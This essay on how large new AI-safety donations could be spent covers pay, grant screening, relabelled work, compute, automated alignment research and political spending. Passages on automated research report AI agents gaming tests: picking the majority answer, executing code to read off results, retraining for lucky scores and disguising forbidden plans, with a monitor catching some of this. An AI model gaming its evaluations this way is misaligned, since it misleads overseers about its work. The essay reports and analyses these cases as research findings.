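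Higher pay also makes groups more dependent on their largest donor. A group of 20 people costs $4 million a year at $200,000 each and $8 million at $400,000. If small donors give it $2 million, their share falls from half to a quarter, and the group has to get the rest from CG or another very large funder. New donors would reduce dependence on CG, but The Next Web points out that founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate gifts all trace back to the same few AI companies.

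The worst case is a surge that is later reversed. Suppose budgets double, with headcount rising by 30% and pay by 54%. If budgets then fall to their original level and pay does not, the field can afford only 65% as many people as before the surge, and half of those employed at the peak would lose their jobs. Employers find it hard to cut salaries, so the field could spend several years smaller than if the surge had never happened.

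Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a "stabilization" payment to research grants, which universities would save to support researchers when funding levels off. A safety non-profit that saved an extra 10% of its budget every year for five years would have enough to cover six months of spending at that level. Donors could also pay for scarce people with one-off bonuses, which are easier to stop than higher salaries.

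## Weaker applicants and work relabelled as AI safety

Higher salaries and larger grants also change who applies. If money that is easy to get mostly attracts people with little to offer, the average quality of applicants falls, which is called adverse selection. This can happen even when every applicant is honest, since someone with a weak project may sincerely believe in it.

Relabelling means calling work AI safety to get it funded when it would have gone ahead anyway. The work may be excellent, but the donor has changed little except who pays for it. Relabelling differs from fraud, which involves a false statement, such as a made-up team or budget. It also differs from honest broadening of the field, as when the UK's Alignment Project funded economists to study incentives for AI systems. To tell honest broadening from relabelling, a funder has to know what the applicant would have done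 without the grant, which is rarely clear from the application.

### How weak proposals get through a good screen

Suppose a funder's reviewers approve 80% of good proposals and 10% of poor ones. If they receive 100 of each, they fund 80 good projects and 10 poor ones, so 11% of grants go to poor work. If word spreads and the number of poor proposals rises to 1,000, the same reviewers, working just as carefully, fund 80 good projects and 100 poor ones, and the poor share rises to 56%.

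The 100 poor grants waste money and reviewers' time, even if money is plentiful enough that they don't displace the 80 good ones. At two hours per application, reading time grows from 400 hours to 2,200, or from ten weeks of one person's work to more than a year.

A falling funding bar could make this worse. One commenter on the December 2025 post *The funding conversation we left unfinished* pointed out that marginal projects are easier to game because the applicants are less tested and funders know less about the subject.

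### Would free spending attract grifters?

That post revived an argument effective altruists were having in spring 2022, just before the FTX money disappeared. It quotes an earlier warning about people who boasted online that they had won grants by pretending to care about a cause. The person who gave the warning admitted the evidence was hearsay.

Ben Kuhn made a more systematic case that May. He thought the biggest risk of lavish spending was grift, in which people take the money without sharing the donors' aims. Others had worried more about the spending looking bad or clouding people's judgment. Kuhn feared that grifters would seek influence, favor colleagues who wouldn't expose them and obstruct the flow of information, until honest people left. Without countermeasures, he expected the movement to end up close to 100% grift. He considered this a greater danger than the direct loss of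 money, because losing half the money to grifters would only halve the good it did.

The argument drew on large companies, where managers who put their own promotion first tend to overtake those who put the work first. Kuhn had little direct evidence from effective altruism, mainly second-hand remarks about how easy it was to get free things and one grantee's admission that their case was tenuous by the donors' own standards.

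One commenter replied that funders were stricter than their reputation and would want to see results before giving more. Another doubted that grift would take over and thought 25% of spending was more plausible, because colleagues watch each other and a determined swindler can make more money elsewhere. But when someone asked which AI safety organizations had found it harder to raise money because of poor results, the only answer gave one public example. Results in AI safety can take years to judge, so requiring them is a weaker safeguard there than in a field like bed-net distribution.

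Some readers rejected the sharp line between grifters and everyone else. A founder whose project is failing may exaggerate slightly in a report to keep the staff employed, then do it again the next year. This seems a more likely problem for AI safety than swindlers taking over, and vetting applicants won't prevent it, because the founder was honest when the funder checked. The new fund described in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* aims to tolerate failure, which makes sense for early-stage projects, but it will have to distinguish experiments that failed from ones that nobody seriously tried.

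Grantmakers' own experience is fairly reassuring. Hazell feared that people would try to deceive him at Coefficient Giving (CG), but this was much less of a problem than he expected. He found most of the people he dealt with relatively honest and well-intentioned, though he said that grifters exist and that spotting them is part of the job. However, he left before the new money arrived, and grantmakers can't count the deceptions they fail to detect.

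The blogger Zvi, in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, was more worried about insiders. Zvi had recommended grants for that fund and feared that effective altruism was becoming political, biased towards insiders and "increasingly Goodharted", meaning that people were learning to satisfy evaluators' measures instead of the goals behind them. A funder who looks only for outside swindlers would miss these problems.

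*Are we now in the vulture-feeding business?* (2026) questions whether it is wise to publicize Ransohoff's forecast of the coming money, which could attract scammers. Some employees of leading AI companies say they already get up to 20 unsolicited emails a week from charities and wealth managers. Most of the senders are presumably legitimate, but the volume suggests that news of the money has spread well beyond the field.

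### When ordinary AI research counts as safety

Other work is easy to relabel as AI safety when the term is defined broadly. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about, for example, its inputs and goals. Making a medical chatbot less prone to mistakes would qualify. An older research agenda, which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits with turning philosophers' concerns into technical work, was narrower and listed five problems. But one of them was keeping systems reliable when conditions change, which any company selling AI also wants.

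In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks track general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, based on 12 standard tests in subjects such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. Then they checked whether the models that ranked highest on capability also ranked highest on each safety benchmark. In the table, a high positive figure means more capable models tend to look safer, and a negative figure means they tend to look less safe.

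| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
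| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to general capability. A developer could raise its scores on these by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. They name three causes: grant applications, corporate public relations, and a habit of treating anything by a famous safety researcher as safety research. They didn't measure how often any of these happens.

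Research that uses the benchmark can still be useful despite a high correlation. For example, a team can test whether a new training method makes the same model more truthful. Ren and colleagues say that researchers often stop controlling for the model in this way once a benchmark becomes popular. Their criticism is less fair to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with a correlation of 78%. Its creators wanted it for experiments on whether people can get truthful answers from an AI that knows more than they do, and a model's raw score doesn't measure that. The models in the study are also old now, so a funder would need to repeat the calculation with current ones.

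According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), work on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending or restricting them rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the most theoretical area, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. That could have happened without any theorist leaving if the total number of papers had grown 29-fold. *Whose Safety?* attributes the shift to the spread of chat models. Some of the newer work may be relabelled, but the percentages don't measure how much.

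A better test may be the kind of evidence a project would produce. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that most AI research shows what a system can do, but alignment research has to show that nobody can make it do certain things. On this view, a system's failures in 0.1% of cases matter more than its score of 99.9%. A reviewer could ask applicants what result would prove their safety claim wrong and how hard they would look for it. Someone who has relabelled a performance project as safety work may struggle to answer. A good theorist may struggle too, so this can't be the only test.

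Nanotechnology had similar trouble. When governments began to fund it generously in the 2000s, critics complained that chemists and materials scientists were relabelling their existing work. The label was often accurate, because the usual definition covers anything between about 1 and 100 nanometers in size, which includes a lot of ordinary chemistry.

### Research the AI companies would have done anyway

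Donors can cause relabelling too. Critics expect donors who got rich from Anthropic shares to favour research that AI companies need for their products, such as making models follow instructions more reliably.

Suppose a donor pays $10 million for a project that a company had an 80% chance of doing itself. On average, only one in five such grants funds a project that would not otherwise have happened, so each extra project costs $50 million. The other four grants may still help if they get the work done sooner. If having the results a year earlier is worth 20% of the project's value, the average grant achieves 20% + 0.8 × 20%, or 36%, of what it would if the company had no chance of doing the project. It achieves more if the company would have kept its results secret and the grantee publishes them for every developer to use. This is a decent case for funding some of the work, but a donor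 with good alternatives should usually prefer research that no company has a reason to do.

Another commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* was more concerned about donors' conflicts of interest than about a student who fakes interest to get a free trip. Charities might avoid criticizing a company their donors own stock in. Grantmakers might stop recommending groups that want to pause AI development, even to clients with no stake in the industry. The commenter suggested that organizations disclose and cap how much of their money comes from people with large AI holdings, and that the most sensitive groups refuse large gifts from such donors.

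A group that caps the share of its budget coming from the AI industry also limits how much it can grow. If it raises $3 million elsewhere and sets the cap at a quarter, it can accept only $1 million from the industry, however much is offered.

One way to check the charge would be to see, in five years, whether groups that called for binding limits on AI companies have grown more slowly than the rest of the field. Slower growth wouldn't prove bias, since those groups might have had weaker plans.

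### Applications written by AI

AI has made it much easier to write a convincing application. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) describes Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon's study of 12 research funders. Applications rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025, and those for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships rose by 142%. Only 5% of applications fell below the quality threshold in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018. Rees and Wilsdon say it isn't yet possible to tell how much of this is due to AI. Rees expects agents that write and submit proposals by themselves to make an additional application effortless, according to Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*.

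Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied how this affects selection on Freelancer.com, where people bid for small jobs. They found that before AI writing tools became common, a noticeably more tailored proposal helped a programmer's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26. Tailoring took effort, and better workers put in more. After the tools spread, tailored proposals no longer predicted who would complete the job. In a simulation where written proposals carried no information, employers hired the best fifth of workers 19% less often and the worst fifth 14% more often.

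Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that employers relied more on reputation after the website launched its own writing tool. The link between tailored letters and callbacks weakened by 52%, while the link between reputation and callbacks grew 22% stronger, which helps established workers at the expense of newcomers. They found no change in overall hiring, pay or job completion in the first five months, so the harm may be smaller than the simulation suggests, or slower to appear.

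Awarding a research grant is a much bigger decision than hiring someone for a $200 programming job, and AI safety grantmakers often speak to applicants before deciding. But interviews take time, and funders choose whom to interview largely from what applicants have written. If AI helped 30% of poor proposals pass, instead of 10%, 79% of the grants made by the funder with 1,000 poor applicants would go to poor projects.

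Banning AI-written applications probably won't help. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) decided in July 2025 not to fund proposals substantially developed by AI, but Rees and Wilsdon think nobody can enforce such a rule. They would rather funders judged researchers' past and current work.

### What the defenses cost

The table compares three defenses for the funder with 100 good and 1,000 poor applicants. Its figures are based on the assumptions that a second reviewer is as accurate as the first and makes mistakes independently, that half of the good applicants and 5% of the poor ones have a track record, and that 90% of good projects and 20% of poor ones pass a review after six months.

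| Defense | Good projects funded | Poor projects funded | Poor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review only | 80 | 100 | 56% |
| Second review of everything that passes | 64 | 10 | 14% |
| Track record required to apply | 40 | 5 | 11% |
| Small first grant, then a review | 72 | 20 | 22% |

A second review works well here, but it means checking 180 more proposals and losing 16 good projects. It would work less well in practice, because a proposal that fools one expert will often fool another.

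Requiring a track record saves reviewers the most time but harms newcomers the most, since the funder loses 40 good projects. Records can also be poor evidence. Galdin and Silbert estimated that visible traits such as reputation on the website accounted for only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability, although a researcher's publications are presumably better evidence than a star rating. Funders that consider only people they already know turn away even more outsiders. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, the fund's former chair says that considering any proposal at any time helped it reach opportunities that other funders didn't see.

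A gentler version, which a commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* calls "proof of novel work", asks applicants to show something useful they have already done on the problem. An unknown applicant can meet this requirement, but only by working unpaid, which favors people with savings. A detailed write-up is also weaker proof of serious thought now that AI can produce one.

Staged grants limit the loss from each mistake. Suppose the funder gives all 180 approved projects $50,000, then another $250,000 to the 92 that pass a six-month review. It spends $32 million, $10 million of it on poor projects. Giving every project $300,000 at the start would cost $54 million, $30 million of it on poor projects. Staging requires 180 extra reviews, which at ten hours each would take one person most of a year, and it stops eight good projects early. Some good people will also turn down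 a job that might last only six months, and six months is too short to judge most theoretical work.

The UK's main public research funder, UKRI, plans to decide on grants faster and rely more on reviews to decide whether to continue them, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*. An AI safety funder that did the same would do some of its checking later, when there are results to assess.

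Paying only for results, for example through prizes, protects the donor best if both sides can define the result in advance. But it excludes people who can't afford to work first and get paid later, and people can game it if the measure is bad. A donor who paid for higher scores on TruthfulQA might end up paying only for a larger model.

*We Don’t Need Better Grant Officers; We Need Better Gates* (2026) proposes holding money in escrow until hardware sensors and cryptographic proofs confirm that an AI lab has kept its safety promises. A reply pointed out that donors' grants mostly go to non-profits, academics and small teams, and that funders already specify deliverables when they don't trust a grantee. Sensors could confirm which computations a team had run, but someone would still have to judge whether the research was good.

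Published evaluations could show whether any of these defenses work. The Long-Term Future Fund took a step toward this with *The Grant Decision Boundary*, which describes fictionalized versions of grants it narrowly accepted or rejected. Disguising the cases protects applicants but prevents outsiders from checking the decisions. People can also learn what to write in an application from examples that nearly passed.

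A funder could instead pay outsiders to assess a random sample of finished grants and publish the totals. In a sample of 20, about 11 would be poor if the true share were 56%, and about two if it were 11%, so even a small sample would reveal a serious problem. At 40 hours per grant, the work would take one person about five months. The main drawback is that a funder waiting two years for results could make hundreds more grants before finding out that its screen had failed.

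## Buying computing power

A donor who worries about weak applicants could buy computing power, or compute, because its quality doesn't depend on who applies. An hour on a rented GPU, the type of chip that trains and runs AI models, is the same product for every research group. Cloud companies also sell GPU time in bulk, so a donor can spend tens of millions of dollars through a single contract. Compute therefore seems able to absorb very large sums without many more grantmakers or researchers.

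### What the money would buy

Renting 1,000 GPUs for a year uses 8.76 million GPU-hours, which cost about $22 million at $2.50 an hour. Most current prices for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, are higher than that. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, updated in November, gives a range of $2 to $12 an hour for GPUs rented on demand and a market median of about $3.39. Narahari writes for a company that rents out GPUs, but IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated this October, lists a price above that median, $5.97 an hour, for capacity reserved on Amazon's cloud. Long contracts can be cheaper. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put the one-year contract price at $2.35 an hour in March 2026.

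| Type of rental | Price per GPU-hour | 1,000 GPUs for a year | GPUs that $1 billion rents for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $20.6 million | 48,600 |
| On demand, median, November 2026 | $3.39 | $29.7 million | 33,700 |
| Reserved on Amazon's cloud, October 2026 | $5.97 | $52.3 million | 19,100 |

The market is large enough for purchases of this size. Epoch AI estimated that the best-funded AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Safety donors would be minor customers, so they would raise the price of compute much less than they would raise the pay of research leads. AI companies can still raise the price of compute for everyone. The price of renting compute for a year rose by 38% in the five months to March, and SemiAnalysis found that providers had sold out of on-demand GPUs of every type.

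Buying compute also saves less vetting than it seems to, because someone has to decide who can use it. If a funder divided 1,000 GPUs among 100 teams, each team would get 10 GPUs, worth about $300,000 a year at the median price. That is slightly more than the Future Fund's average AI grant in 2022. Choosing the teams would take about as much work as making 100 ordinary grants, unless most of the teams were already grantees.

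### Which safety research needs a lot of compute

Some researchers deliberately train models with known flaws, such as a hidden goal, to see whether their tests can find the flaws. Each new flaw or larger model requires another training run. Interpretability researchers need enough GPUs to hold an entire model while they record what happens inside it. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 72 billion parameters takes up 144 gigabytes, so it doesn't fit on a single H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory.

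Repeated evaluations can cost even more. Suppose an AI agent does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 long tasks. A tester would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At an assumed $10 per run, that costs $30,000, and finding a failure ten times as rare would cost $300,000. Each new version of the model would need testing again.

Theory and policy research need little compute, and neither do many useful experiments on small models. In the August 2026 study of automated researchers by Chen and colleagues, each half-hour training run would cost around $2 on a rented GPU. Safety work doesn't dominate compute budgets even inside AI companies. Anthropic estimated that it used 6% of the company's AI research compute in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). Anthropic noted that safety research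 usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the 6% doesn't measure its whole safety effort.

Nobody seems to have added up what safety groups outside the AI companies spend on compute. Some get it free through shared clusters, government schemes for researchers or credits that companies donate. Others have large compute budgets. One effective altruist was alarmed to hear of projects that could spend a well-paid researcher's yearly salary on compute within a month.

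Spending inside OpenAI gives a rough idea of how much computing power researchers could use. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI inference a day by mid-August, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Inference means running a finished model, in this case mostly as a coding agent. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 per person at the median and more than $1.75 million per person in the top tenth.

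If technical researchers make up the same share of the safety field as in 2025, there are now about 760 of them. Giving each one the median budget would cost $114 million a year, and the top-tenth budget would cost $1.3 billion. Donors would pay less than this, because some of these researchers work for AI companies that already pay for their compute. OpenAI also priced the usage at what outside customers pay, and its staff might use less if they had to raise the money themselves. Still, agents alone could plausibly absorb a few hundred million dollars a year, and GPUs for experiments would add to that.

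### Can compute replace researchers?

If a person has to design every experiment and interpret the results, extra compute soon stops helping. A researcher who can handle two experiments a week, at $1,700 each, can use about $170,000 of compute a year. With $1 million, the researcher could run larger experiments but not many more of them.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Here, it is the percentage by which a company increases its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If the elasticity is well above 1, compute is a good substitute for people, but if it is close to zero, the company needs the two in nearly fixed proportions, like the trucks and drivers in the earlier example.

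Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity for AI research using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted the equation

ln(*K*/*H*) = constant + σ ln(*w*/*r*),

where *K* is research compute, *H* is staff, *w* is the wage, *r* is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity. They got 2.58, which makes compute a very good substitute for researchers. Then they allowed for the growing size of the best models, which makes an experiment on a near-frontier model more expensive. This gave an estimate of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments, and vice versa.

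The two estimates differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Neither estimate is reliable, because Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

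The table shows what different elasticities would mean for a group that gets more compute but no more people, assuming the two inputs start out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with twice the compute | With ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 times | 4.6 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 1.8 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

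Unless the elasticity is very close to zero, doubling a group's compute helps by a similar amount in each case. The differences become important with tenfold increases, the scale a donor with $1 billion to give would be considering. A team that experiments on small models is probably closer to the top row, while one that needs to study the largest models is closer to the bottom row, because each experiment gets more expensive as the models grow.

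### When compute pays for research labor

Whitfill and Wu assumed that people did all the thinking in their data. AI agents now do some of it, so money spent on compute can buy research labor as well as experiments. This would weaken the premise that the supply of people and ideas will grow more slowly than money.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an April experiment on weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model trains a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full potential. Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude then worked for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. They used 800 hours of agent time, which cost about $18,000.

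The method worked less well elsewhere. It scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks the agents hadn't seen but only 0.47 on coding tasks, though that was still twice the human result. When the researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's normal training systems, they found no statistically significant improvement. They tested only one idea with a simple scoring method, so this result may be weak evidence about later attempts. But it does show that a method found cheaply on small models may fail on the models people use.

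Chen and colleagues got better results in August, when the methods their agents found for correcting ten faults in small models also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also had Claude Sonnet 5 try to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on automated behavior tests. The released version of Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, had closed 72%.

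Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, and the GPU time to train 150 models would add about $250, not counting evaluation. A funder could therefore buy one such run, or eight hours of a researcher's time, for about $1,200.

At that price, automated research of this kind might not absorb much money. A budget of $1 billion would pay for more than 800,000 runs, and nobody has that many alignment problems with a reliable measure of success. The agents needed three to five benchmarks for each fault, and in an experiment where they optimized for only one, the result didn't generalize. A funder who wants to spend more on automated research will have to pay people to build better tests first, or use agents on longer and more expensive problems.

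### How much research AI already leads

AI companies' own figures suggest that agents are taking on more of this longer work. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). The figure was below 1% in February, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Claude models rated the work, so the exact percentage deserves some caution.

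According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast depending on the analysis. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

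In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks AI's share is below 50%, because a company with more productive researchers has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. He models progress as proportional to *L*^0.55 × *K*^0.45, where *L* is research labor, human or AI, and *K* is compute for experiments. If agents quadrupled a safety group's research labor, its output would rise 2.1-fold with the same experimental compute and fourfold with four times as much. A donor who pays for agents should therefore expect to pay for more GPUs too.

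People still do much of the work that determines whether the rest is worthwhile. When agents at OpenAI successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed human help at least once in over half of them. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that helped create benchmarks and found that people remained pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. People also chose the faults and the benchmarks in the August study.

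### Checking what the agents produce

Once agents can try hundreds of methods in two days, the scarce input will probably be people who can tell which results to believe. Anthropic reached the same conclusion in April, after its agents had gamed even a carefully designed test. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer every time. When the task was to judge whether code was correct, an agent ran the code and read off the result.

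In August, a monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent retrained the same model, hoping for a luckier score. Others copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and none became a reported method. This is encouraging, but the monitor used the same model as the agents, and the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

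Honest results can also mislead. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general abilities, yet instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods. For five faults, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. The methods still passed because the test was too small to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. A funder who read only that the methods had passed would not know that these scores fell.

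*Alignment is not solved* argues that researchers can make up for a model's poor judgment by letting it try many things, keeping the most interesting results and having it repeat them many times. Repetition would expose lucky scores but not a benchmark that measures the wrong thing, since the model would get the same misleading score each time. *Aligning Autoresearch* found that current agents were not good enough at locating the cheating in a piece of research, so funders cannot yet leave all the checking to other agents.

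The time needed to check results could limit how much the field can spend on computing power. If a $1,200 run takes one person a day to check properly, that person can check 250 runs a year, which cost $300,000 in total. Spending $1 billion a year this way would require about 3,300 full-time checkers, more than twice the number of people in the field. More expensive runs would need fewer checkers per dollar if their results took no longer to check. Many engineers and statisticians outside AI safety could probably learn to check code and experiments, but far fewer people can judge whether a good score on today's model is evidence about a much more capable one.

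### Objections to buying compute

Paying for Claude or OpenAI's models returns donors' money to the companies it came from. If an Anthropic founder gives $10 million in shares to a research group that spends the proceeds on Claude, Anthropic gains $10 million in revenue. Groups that want to slow AI development may find this hard to accept. They could rent GPUs and run open-weight models instead, but that would still add to demand for AI chips.

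The research itself may also speed up AI development. The April experiment measured how much performance a strong model could gain from poor supervision, which would interest any company trying to build a more capable model. Fortune (2026) describes a broader disagreement about AI systems that help to build their successors. Some people hope these systems will find new ways to align those successors, while many safety experts fear the process.

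To avoid arguments over which work counts as safety, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring AI companies to set aside a minimum share of their compute for safety research and publish nearly all the resulting code and findings. Publication would make it less attractive to use that compute for a commercial advantage. Donors could also require publication from projects using the compute they buy, which would make it easier to spot capabilities work relabelled as safety research. But if a project found a way to make models more capable, every developer would learn about it.

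Money also can't buy outsiders full access to the strongest models. A research group can pay to use a company's released model, but it can't retrain the model freely or examine an early version. Outsiders could have found the April method but couldn't have discovered that it failed to help Claude Sonnet 4 under Anthropic's own training. Even METR, which had unusually good access, couldn't use unreleased models without restrictions. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Donors with close ties to the companies might do more good by negotiating access than by paying for another thousand GPUs.

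Cost-effectiveness is also hard to judge. The effective altruist who worried about compute budgets thought that organizations consider at least briefly whether to create a new job but might approve an expensive experiment with hardly any review. One reply was that a project worth a researcher's time is very unlikely to stop being worthwhile because it needs $10,000 of compute. That argument is convincing for $10,000, but not for a $1 million training run. Before paying for such a run, a funder could ask which results would change what the team does next, and whether a smaller run would settle the question.

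Another respondent thought most experiments of this kind were not worth funding at any price, because AI companies already run many of them and the results may not apply to far more capable AI. A donor who agrees would buy almost none of this compute.

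## Political and advocacy spending

Donors who doubt that alignment research can succeed may prefer to pay for campaigns to slow or regulate AI. Politics can also absorb large sums quickly, because a few staff can buy tens of millions of dollars' worth of television time, online ads and mailings in weeks. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the cryptocurrency industry spent more than $64 million on one Senate race in Ohio, where its candidate lost.

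How much a group needs to spend depends on how much its opponents spend. Suppose a group's chance of success equals its share of all the money spent, and its opponents spend $30 million. Raising its own budget from $10 million to $30 million increases its chance from 25% to 50%, and another $20 million increases it to about 63%. If the opponents then also raise their budget to $50 million, its chance falls back to 50%, and each side has spent an extra $20 million without improving its odds. Politics can therefore absorb almost any amount of money without any benefit.

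Most of the new wealth came too late for the November 2026 midterm elections, so the next federal elections it could influence on a large scale are in 2028.

### What AI groups spent on the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs did much of the political spending on AI. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but can't give any to a candidate.

Leading the Future supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It and its affiliated groups raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS.

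Anthropic gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) of Public First, which wants stronger AI safeguards. Anthropic (2026) says neither gift can be used to influence a candidate's election, but a gift for public education can free other donors' money for campaigns. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that in the second quarter Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to a super PAC that backs Democrats.

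*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million on races. Industry groups spent $27.9 million, and groups that favor regulation spent $44.4 million, about 1.6 times as much. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats. The table shows the New York primary that attracted the most money and some of the closest general-election races.

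| Race | AI groups' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Industry groups: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
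| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz. Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

About 95% of Public First's money in these races went to the losing side, mainly because of its support for Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. His defeat may have hurt the cause less than it hurt donors, since the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

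Overall win rates look much better, but they can mislead because a group can raise its rate by backing favorites. According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 25 of the first 28 candidates Leading the Future backed won their primaries. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the crypto network Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

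Two smaller groups that favor regulation, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, opposed 11 candidates, and all 11 lost. This is weak evidence that their money mattered. If each target already had a 90% chance of losing, all 11 would lose about 31% of the time. The chance would be higher in a year when one party did well everywhere, and this was a good year for Democrats. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) says it is unclear how much AI affected the results. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more voters cited corruption or the cost of living.

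Leading the Future began with around $100 million and had just over $20 million left unspent, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its spending on races accounts for only part of the difference, so the rest presumably went to issue advertising, affiliated groups and overheads, unless the original sum included pledges. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. If so, political spending can also reach a point where more money doesn't help, even with plenty of airtime to buy.

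### Which money can legally go to politics

US law lets individuals do much more in politics than charities can, as the table shows. Olson reported that Anthropic itself has ruled out using the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

| Where the money is | Lobbying | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| A person's own account | Any amount, through a 501(c)(4) | $3,500 per candidate per election, plus any amount through a super PAC |
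| Private foundation | No grants for lobbying itself, but general support for charities that lobby | Nothing |
| Donor-advised fund (DAF) | Mostly just gifts to charities that lobby within their limits | Nothing |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Nothing | Nothing |

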